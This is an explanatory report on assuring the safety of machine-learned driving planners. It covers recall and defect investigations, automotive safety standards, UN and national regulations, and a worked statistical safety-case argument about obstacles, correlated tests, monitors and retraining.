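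NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas in October 2025, after reports of cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes while using Full Self-Driving. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA said Tesla had acted to fix the problem. A fix for one junction has the same limitation as a test on 12 known school buses, because the fault may remain at junctions that nobody has reported. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a cause, and because Tesla's system relies on a supervising driver, each incident also involves a person who didn't intervene in time.

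In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 SU7 cars because their motorway driver assistance could fail to recognise, warn of or handle extreme situations. The regulator didn't specify which situations. In March 2025, an SU7 had hit a barrier at a motorway lane closure seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system, and three people died. There is less public evidence about driverless cars in China. News reports in August 2025 described a robotaxi from the technology company Baidu falling into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside, but gave no technical cause.

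### What gets into the record and what stays out

A failure is more likely to become public if the car hits something, because a crash can trigger a mandatory report. One such report prompted NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation into a January collision. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone triggers no such report, so NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. The Austin violations came to light because the buses had cameras, but no comparable network of cameras would record the parked-van shortcut.

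Companies also decide for themselves when an event amounts to a defect. Many of the details in this section are public because Waymo filed recalls, and Waymo has driven far more driverless miles than its American rivals. A company with fewer recalls may have safer software, fewer miles or a higher threshold for filing.

Developers hold most of the information that could distinguish a learned shortcut from another fault. In its December 2025 request about school buses, NHTSA asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, and for a short explanation of the car's decision. With that material, investigators could tell a wrong forecast from a poor response to a correct one. They would still have to alter the scene and rerun the software to find out which cue the forecast depended on.

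NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, the 19 violations in Austin don't give a failure rate. The rate would be 1.9% for 1,000 encounters and 0.019% for 100,000. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company's filing gives neither the rate for human drivers nor the rate for Waymo's cars.

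## What standards and regulators require

After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, NHTSA asked the company for video and predicted paths. Standards and approval rules apply earlier, when a developer has to justify putting its software on the road. They differ in how much the developer must show about the causes of unsafe behaviour.

### Unsafe behaviour without a fault

The car industry's main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, deals with *functional safety*, or protection against malfunctions. Engineers rate the hazard from a malfunction, such as brakes that don't respond, by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily a driver could keep control. For the worst hazards, a usual target is less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. The standard also covers programming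 errors, which engineers look for by checking code against written requirements.

Suppose the planner that has learned the parked-van shortcut runs on two computers that check each other's output. If a memory error corrupts one computer's output, the outputs no longer match and the car can stop safely. But if the shortcut leads the planner to pull out into oncoming traffic, both computers calculate the same path, so the check finds no fault. The hardware works, and the code runs the network exactly as trained. Checking the code against its requirements wouldn't help either, because nobody wrote down how the network should recognise a safe gap.

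A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. ISO (2022) defines the *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are weaknesses in how a function is specified or how well it performs. BSI's *Driving safety forward* explains that the risk is of hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here assume a planner with the parked-van shortcut, except for the pickup.

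| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A van parked on a one-way street |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pickup towed at an angle, after the Phoenix collisions but before Waymo's update |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A van parked on a two-way street with a car approaching, if nobody has tested this |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A carnival float that nobody thought to test but the planner would handle |

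The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can address a known hazard by improving the system or excluding the scenario from the ODD. They have to search for unknown hazards, and a draft of the ISO standard covers that search in a separate chapter.

A long-tail scene that the vehicle would handle badly starts in Area 3. Discovering the scene moves it to Area 2, and successfully repairing the vehicle's behavior moves it to Area 1. For a fleet that faces 100,000 rare kinds of surprise, each repair shrinks Area 3 only slightly.

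A shortcut is harder to place because the areas classify scenarios, and a shortcut is an insufficiency that makes some scenarios hazardous and leaves others safe. Engineers who have watched the planner pass hundreds of parked vans may put "parked van" in Area 1, even though the van on the two-way street belongs in Area 3. A software update can also make a scenario in Area 1 hazardous again, as Waymo's September 2025 release did with some school bus encounters.

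### A safety case that continues after launch

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is an American standard for autonomous vehicles, first published in 2020, that focuses on the safety case. It requires the safety case to cover the vehicle and everything that supports its safety, and it requires records such as a hazard log. The standard's scope describes these requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

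According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard provides criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe what one looks like. Assessors check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. A developer could include tests that delete road users or blank the cameras, and an assessor could ask why a safety case lacks them.

UL 4600 also requires monitoring after launch through *safety performance indicators*. According to the presentation *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), these indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines how to argue that such indicators support a safety case.

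The question about assumptions is the most useful for finding shortcuts. For example, a safety case might claim that the car pulls out around a stopped vehicle only when it can see that the opposite lane is clear. An indicator could count how often the car pulls out while something blocks its view of that lane. If the developer expected this at most once in 10,000 manoeuvres and the fleet logs 30 cases in 50,000, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has come close to a collision.

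More general indicators, such as distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, could miss a planner that pulls out without checking, because it keeps a normal distance from everything until a car comes the other way. Both indicators did distinguish crashes from normal driving in a European Commission test, with AUCs of 0.883 and 0.832 respectively. The test used recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

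### Gaps in the training data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to the machine-learning parts of a vehicle. It describes properties of such systems that developers can use to support a claim that the risk is not unreasonable. It doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

ISO devotes a separate clause to data. Developers in effect treat the dataset as a safety-related component by setting requirements for its contents, checking whether it meets them, considering what harm the gaps could cause and maintaining it as conditions change. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes processes for setting and verifying such requirements. Distribution shift matters both at launch, when the recordings may not match the intended ODD, and afterwards, when the roads may change.

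Even a short list of conditions can produce too many combinations to cover completely. If engineers describe scenes by 10 factors, such as weather and street type, and each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Covering every pair of values is much easier, since there are 45 pairs of factors with 16 combinations each, or 720. A check of all pairs would reveal that "parked van ahead" never occurs with "oncoming car" in the recordings, but only if engineers had put both on the list. Adding recordings of that pair to the training data could also reduce the network's reliance on the van alone.

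*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, applies the standard to an object detector. A detector is an easier case than a planner because a person can usually identify the right label, whereas several paths may be safe in the same scene.

Developers follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or a contract requires them.

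### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can adopt through their own rulemaking.

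Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require a safety case and an audited *safety management system* (the organisation and procedures a manufacturer uses to control risk). The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under Regulation 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible (UN News, 2026). This gives an authority grounds to ask whether a simulator was trained on the same recordings as the planner.

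After launch, manufacturers must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include driving outside the ODD.

The ODD is also the main protection when a vehicle moves to a new place. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft template requires manufacturers to state the ODD's geographic limits, road types, weather and traffic conditions. These limits matter because countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals. In principle, a car approved in a country that drives on the right could be sold in one that drives on the left without a second approval, so the first authority has to check that the evidence covers both. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's expertise would also apply to authorities receiving another country's approval. The UK replied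 that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Moving to a new place does not always mean moving to a new type of road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists a proposed edit to the accompanying guidance that would expand a phrase about "no new behaviours or traffic flows" to mention traffic density and types of moving road user. The policies that transferred badly between Boston and Singapore suggest that road geometry deserves the same attention.

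The rules are less clear about when a retrained model needs a new review. UN vehicle regulations usually require a manufacturer to notify the authority of changes to an approved type, and the authority then decides whether the approval still holds. A separate regulation on software updates requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects an approved system, so the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a retrained model needs review.

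Sandhu and colleagues also note that the framework assumes the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. Methods that adapt a planner's parameters on the road, such as the one Fang and colleagues tested, seem to conflict with this assumption.

### Rules in Europe, the United States and China

| Place | Safety case | Who reviews the evidence before launch | Does a new place trigger review? | Does a retrained model trigger review? |
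|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety concept and supporting evidence | Type-approval authority | Yes, if it changes the approved ODD; member states also regulate operation | If it changes what the authority approved |
| UK | The 2024 Act leaves the evidence to later rules | Transport secretary | Yes, if outside the authorised locations | Depends on the conditions of authorisation |
| US federal | No | Nobody | No | No |
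| California | In rules proposed in 2025 | Department of Motor Vehicles | Yes, if outside the permitted ODD | Not by itself |
| China | Probably, under a standard that applies from July 2027 | Industry ministry | Local permission to operate | Yes, for over-the-air changes to automated driving |

The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to report data from vehicles in use. The rules also set criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios and risks. Under the small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

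*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of vehicles for one use, automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD).

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally". The government must publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. An authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, so a company can't simply start using it on a new kind of road. The Act sets the standard of driving but doesn't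 specify how to test a learned planner.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, but it does this after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the UN template would need a separate domestic process to become American law.

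NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance. The proposed topics include safety cases and driving through work zones, and the agency will accept comments until July 2027. Its other work in 2026 has been partly deregulatory. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes 14 rules published in June to remove obsolete text from vehicle standards.

Bills in Congress would go further. The SELF DRIVE Act would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, the BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of automated trucks to make a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones.

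California has more control than the federal government before launch. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, must describe its operational design domain and must apply again to expand it. The department can also restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Rules it proposed in 2025 would also require a safety case.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721, on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told a UN meeting that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, so they probably require a safety case. China also has the clearest rule on software changes. Since 2021, its industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without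 approval.

### The right cues or good behaviour in tests

None of these rules appears to require a developer to show which cues a planner uses. According to Sidley, the draft UN template requires a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving. A planner that slows at junctions because of the road layout would seem to meet this requirement in any test where a cyclist is at a junction. An authority could ask for deletion tests as part of the safety case, but NHTSA doesn't mention them in its outline of the draft. According to a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them.

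ISO 21448 comes closer to addressing spurious correlations because it requires engineers to identify the conditions that trigger a functional insufficiency. To do this well for the parked-van shortcut, they have to ask what the planner responds to. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly leads them to ask which patterns a model might learn from the training data. Following either standard doesn't guarantee that they will find the answer.

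The EU's rules on valet parking include something close to a direct test of whether a car responds to an obstacle and not just to the place. The tester places a small object on the car's path, checks that the car stops, then removes the object and checks that the car continues. The tester repeats this behind a curve, at several points on ramps and in a parking space. Only the object changes, so the place alone can't explain the car's response. Cercola and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using matched scenes with and without an obstacle.

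A similar test for the parked-van shortcut would keep the van in place and add or remove an oncoming car. The parking test is easier because the car moves slowly and can stop almost at once. The regulation also lists the object's positions, so a developer could train for them, although the authority may add other conditions.

### Outcomes or the development process

An *outcome-based* rule states what a vehicle must achieve and leaves the method to the developer. A *process-based* rule governs how the developer collects data, trains and tests models, and controls changes. The UN rules combine the two. The law firm Shoosmiths calls them outcomes-based in *UN automated driving regulation*, but the co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

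The European suppliers' association CLEPA supports the outcome-based approach and, in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), praises the UN framework as "strictly technology-neutral". A rule written for modular systems, such as a requirement to inspect the list of detected objects, might make little sense for an end-to-end planner. Detailed rules can also become outdated, and developers can end up training their systems to pass a fixed set of tests. The public also has more interest in whether a car avoids collisions than in how its network represents the road.

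Nobody can measure the most important outcomes, such as deaths, before launch, so regulators have to rely on tests that may not reveal whether a model depends on spurious correlations.

Consumer Reports (2026) accepts the goal of matching a competent and careful driver but argues that this goal needs objective criteria. It also wants independent assessment, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asks companies to report miles driven along with crashes, which would make comparisons like Waymo's possible for Waymo's rivals.

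The Netherlands has made the clearest proposal for regulating how manufacturers develop and maintain AI. In October 2026, it suggested that they have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. An auditor could then find that a company had recorded parked vans almost entirely on one-way streets, which a good test score would not reveal.

But the Dutch proposal also aims to avoid AI-specific test procedures and having to re-approve each model update. Authorities would not have to review every minor release, but safety would depend heavily on the company's own checks. An auditor who looked only at the process would have found no difference between the retrained versions of QEANet that gave different results about which neighbours were helpful.

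Scrutiny of the process would therefore help most if it required developers to test a planner with altered inputs and repeat the tests after retraining. A general promise to manage data well would help much less. In October 2026, Japan opened a discussion that could lead to such a requirement. It raised concerns about end-to-end systems, including that outsiders can see little of how they make decisions and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. It proposed that regulators identify the main issues, consider requirements specific to these systems and then amend the rules. A separate UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

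## A safety argument for a learned planner, worked through

Regulators increasingly require a safety case but leave most of its contents to the developer. A safety case starts from a *claim*, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car doesn't hit stationary obstacles". The *evidence* includes test results, crash records and audits. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and its *assumptions* are statements used without proof.

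A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim may be false or its evidence may not support it. A video of the car hitting a parked van would contradict the claim directly. If it turned out that every test used the same van, the claim could still be true, but the tests would be much weaker evidence for it. A suspected shortcut usually weakens the evidence in this way, because the test results are genuine but prove less than the developer thought.

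*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, argues that existing methods worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. Among other remedies, it proposes a systematic search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a case written this way is complete only when the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, applies the approach to end-to-end driving software.

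### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora publishes its safety claims as a tree. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and five claims support it. Three are that the vehicle is safe when everything works, when a part fails, and in cases of foreseeable misuse or unavoidable events. The other two are that Aurora corrects the safety problems it identifies and that it is a trustworthy organisation. A planner that relies on a shortcut would mainly threaten the claim about normal operation, since no part has failed.

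Lower claims are more specific, such as the claim that Aurora measures safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. The company develops the evidence for each claim internally, as test results, reviews and audits. It released a 75-page safety report before its driverless trucks began running between Dallas and Houston, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*.

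Waymo presents its safety case in tables instead of a tree. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that each of the company's test methods has an acceptance criterion, the result that the software must achieve. The safety case has to show that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence of meeting it. Each table has columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. Waymo added the last two to reduce confirmation bias, and the people who write the case did not develop the test methods.

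One of these methods compares Waymo's software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in conflicts that other road users start. Favarò and colleagues state that this method doesn't cover conflicts that the Waymo vehicle starts. A car that pulls out around a parked van into oncoming traffic starts the conflict itself, so another method would have to find that shortcut.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. They include predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often engineers still find new scenarios that could cause severe injuries. The paper gives no numerical targets. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of claim Waymo and Aurora make, but not most of the evidence or the counter-arguments the companies rejected.

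### AMLAS and the learned component

The companies' frameworks cover the whole vehicle and the organisation behind it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The table applies the six stages of AMLAS to a planner, using invented examples.

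| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Assigns some of the vehicle's safety requirements to the learned component | The planner must not choose a path that hits a stationary object |
| Safety requirements | Makes them measurable | The path ends at least 1 m before the object or passes at least 0.5 m to its side |
| Data | Sets and checks requirements for the recordings | Recordings include unlit, low and partly hidden objects |
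| Model learning | Trains the model and justifies its design | Engineers compare versions with and without ego status |
| Verification | Tests the model against the requirements | The planner faces obstacles at sites absent from its training |
| Deployment | Tests the component inside the vehicle | The brakes can achieve the stops that the planner chooses |

Each stage produces part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS assumes that the requirements assigned to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption. A flawless AMLAS argument could therefore show that a planner meets a requirement that was too weak.

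The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues concentrates on supervised learning from a fixed dataset, particularly classification. It only partly fits planners trained by imitation, and it fits those trained by reinforcement learning less well. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component. A planner has to do far more than that component. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for vision-language-action models.

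### An argument about stationary obstacles

Suppose a developer claims that a car operating within its ODD hits a stationary obstacle in its lane less than once per 10 million miles. All figures in this argument are illustrative.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car encounters an obstacle at most once every 10,000 miles | 200 encounters in 2 million logged miles | Future roads will resemble the logged ones |
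| It hits the obstacle in at most one of 1,000 encounters | 3,000 simulated encounters with no collision | The tests are independent and resemble real encounters |
| The released software behaves like the tested software | Records of the software version and vehicle settings | No later change affects how the car responds to obstacles |

An "encounter" is a situation in which the car must brake or steer to avoid the obstacle. Cars parked at the kerb don't count.

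In 10 million miles, the car has 10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000 encounters, so it may fail in at most one of them on average. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests would be

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

Passing all 3,000 tests therefore supports the required rate at 95% confidence, as under the rule of three. This requirement is strict, since a car that fails on average only once in 5,000 encounters would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 3,000 tests.

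The encounter rate is uncertain too. Logging 200 encounters in 2 million miles is consistent with a true rate as high as one every 8,700 miles. At that rate, the car could fail no more than once in about 1,150 encounters, and the developer would need about 3,450 tests.

### Tests that repeat each other

Suppose the 3,000 tests use 60 simulated streets, with 50 obstacle positions on each. If the planner recognises one position on a street, it will probably recognise the others. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent tests is

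n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of tests, m is the number per street, and ρ measures how strongly results on the same street go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

| ρ | Equivalent independent tests | Failure rate supported | Collisions per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 508 | 1 in 170 | 6 |
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 20 | 50 |

Even a weak correlation between results makes the tests far less informative. If the planner passed every test, the results give no information about ρ, so engineers would have to estimate it from earlier versions that failed some tests, or avoid the problem by using each street only once.

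Using 3,000 different streets would largely answer this defeater. But if one simulator produced them all, the streets may share a peculiarity, such as unusually sharp edges around objects. Repeating a sample of the tests with dummy obstacles on a closed course would reduce that doubt, though a closed course has its own peculiarities.

### A cue in every test

Now suppose the planner brakes for lit rear lights rather than the obstacle. Every test uses a stopped vehicle with its lights on, so the planner passes all 3,000, however many streets they cover. On the road, 2% of obstacles are unlit trailers, pallets and fallen ladders. If the planner hits all of these, it will have 20 collisions in 10 million miles.

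A planner that always fails on one kind of obstacle breaks the claim if that kind makes up more than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Always failing on a dozen kinds that each make up 1 in 10,000 would also break it. Sampling the tests at random from real encounters would expose the failure on unlit obstacles, because about 60 of the 3,000 tests would include one, but it would often miss failures on the rarer kinds.

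Engineers could test the cue directly with matched scenes, like those in which Alpamayo-1.5 often failed to stop. They would show the planner the same van with its lights on and off, then the same street without the van, keeping the car's speed history the same in each scene. If the plan changes only when the van is removed, the lights are not the cue. The planner may still rely on other cues that nobody thought to alter.

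### A different city

The developer then expands to a city with many double-parked vans, where the car encounters an obstacle every 2,000 miles, or 5,000 times in 10 million miles. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would now mean five collisions instead of one, although the planner is no worse. To restore the original claim, the developer would need about 15,000 independent tests without a failure.

Engineers can measure the encounter rate before launch through supervised driving in the new city. After 200,000 miles, the car would have had about 100 encounters, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. They would also need to check whether the kinds of obstacle are different there, since 3,000 tests with stopped cars are weak evidence about market stalls that extend into the road. The rate may still change after a storm or during a festival that the supervised driving missed.

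### A monitor with the same blind spot

The developer might add a monitor that brakes when the planner fails to. The chance of a collision in an encounter is then

P(collision) = P(planner fails) × P(monitor misses | planner fails)

Suppose the planner fails on one obstacle in 100 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the failures were independent, the car would hit one obstacle in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate. But low sun that hides a van from the planner's cameras also hides it from a monitor that uses the same cameras. If the monitor misses 30% of the obstacles on which the planner fails, the car hits one obstacle in 333, three times the permitted rate.

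Engineers can test this by running the monitor on encounters in which the planner failed. If it catches all of about 30 independent failures, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10% of failures. But at one failure per 100 encounters, finding 30 takes about 3,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole system would take.

Feeding the monitor deliberately bad paths is quicker, but it tests the monitor only in scenes the engineers chose, not in those where the planner fails. Giving the monitor a different kind of sensor from the planner's makes the two less likely to fail together, but heavy rain or an error in their shared map could still affect both.

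### After retraining

A retrained planner needs new evidence because it may rely on different cues. Repeating 3,000 simulated tests is relatively easy, but each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. If ten successive versions all have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh set of tests, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. If engineers instead reuse one set and fix every failure they see, a later version may pass because they have tuned it to those tests.

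A team that didn't train the planner should therefore hold back fresh encounters for the final check and record every failed attempt. Some doubt remains because the fresh encounters may leave out the same kinds of obstacle as the old ones.

Retraining may also fail to correct the original fault. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes such faults harder to fix because engineers can't easily tell which training data would change the behaviour.

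### Safeguards that don't need the planner to be right

Guan and colleagues note that public evidence for end-to-end planners is mostly benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. They expect practical systems to need software that limits or monitors the learned planner while the car is driving.

**Independent collision checks.** A simple check compares the planned path with objects detected by lidar or radar and brakes if the car is about to run out of room. The distance it needs is

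d = v × t + v² / (2a)

v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres at 50 km/h. The check can leave the planner alone until then, which avoids many false alarms. At 110 km/h, it needs 87 metres, and it must recognise a low object at that distance.

The check can also brake for steam or an empty cardboard box, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce many unnecessary hard stops. A version that detects only stationary objects wouldn't prevent the car from pulling out in front of an oncoming car. To prevent that, the check would have to forecast how other vehicles will move, and the forecast may depend on the same patterns that misled the planner.

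AMLAS allows a developer to demand less of a learned component when non-learned parts back it up. Some evidence also supports keeping a check separate from the planner. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) fed facts stated by a vision-language model into two learned parts of a planner. The facts changed the planner's choices without improving its driving, whereas a separate fact check made the influence of the model's reasoning easier to verify.

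When the main planner fails or a monitor rejects its path, a simpler, rule-based fallback planner can slow the car, stop in the lane or pull over. Engineers can inspect its rules, and it doesn't learn shortcuts from recordings. But the system has to switch to it in time, and rules written for ordinary roads may work badly around a crash site.

Stopping can also be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites news reports about Waymo's cars during a San Francisco power outage and about a Waymo car that blocked an emergency medical crew responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A power outage can stop many cars at once, and Koopman warns that companies need enough remote staff to handle them.

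The developer could restrict the car's operational design domain (ODD) to roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, where the car needs less distance to stop and a collision is less likely to kill someone. The developer could also exclude heavy rain until it has tested the planner in those conditions. These restrictions work only for conditions that the developer can name and the car can recognise.

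**Staged expansion.** Waymo runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before starting service in a new city (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In July 2026, it was preparing to remove human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By September, it was gradually opening driverless rides to the public in three of those cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo also releases new software to the fleet in phases and sets a maximum mileage, which it divides between cities according to how well it understands each one.

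A mileage limit reduces the harm from an error in the safety case. In the obstacle example with ρ at 0.1, the tests support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 170, or one collision every 1.7 million miles. If the developer limits the first stage to 200,000 miles, it should expect no more than 0.12 collisions. But even at that worst rate, the first stage has an 89% chance of no collisions, so finishing it without one would be little reason to remove the limit.

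**Safety indicators after launch.** Events more common than collisions can reveal a false assumption sooner. Suppose the developer expects the collision check to intervene once per 100 encounters. In the first million miles, the car should have about 100 encounters and one intervention. If that expectation were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of five or more interventions, so the developer should investigate if five occur, even if the car has hit nothing.

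Confirming the collision rate itself takes 30 million miles without a collision. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so its fleet could cover that distance in about eight weeks. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a quarter would need more than seven years and would probably update its software many times in that period. Indicators also miss obstacles that the car never detected, unless people or separate software review the sensor recordings. They can prompt a correction only after the car has exposed the public to the risk.

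### Surprises and partial methods

Koopman doubts developers can anticipate enough defeaters. He argues that edge cases are effectively infinite in number and include new combinations of familiar things. For example, a car should stop and then proceed when someone rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. If a construction worker holds the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it. A planner may have seen thousands of people, poles and stop signs without learning this difference. Koopman thinks handling enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

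He also objects to relying on mileage averages. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he writes that any software update or change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience. Human crash rates vary with conditions, so a company can choose a favourable comparison, and even a fair average can hide concentrations of risk.

Lorenzo Strigini, another safety researcher in the discussion, notes that the classic mileage calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. He also distinguishes deciding whether to allow a vehicle onto the roads in large numbers from judging whether an existing fleet has proved safe enough.

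Waymo agrees that mileage alone isn't enough. Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs both overall crash statistics and judgements about individual situations. No single method covers every hazard, so Waymo combines its twelve criteria and looks for places where one method fills a gap left by another. It can't yet add all the risks into one number, so its Safety Board has to make a judgement. A single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

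Other developers rely more on quantitative evidence. Kodiak uses probabilistic risk assessment, a method from other safety-critical industries, to quantify risk in its safety case. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a vehicle is ready.

Combining partial methods works only if they miss different things. Three methods that each catch 90% of dangerous faults will together miss one fault in 1,000 if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all rely on the same simulator and miss the same faults. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that its combination of methods has worked well on city streets, but its cars' repeated entry into freeway construction zones suggests that the methods shared a gap there, or that the company underestimated a known one. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what doubts Waymo accepted before it let driverless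 cars onto freeways, but its published papers don't list them.
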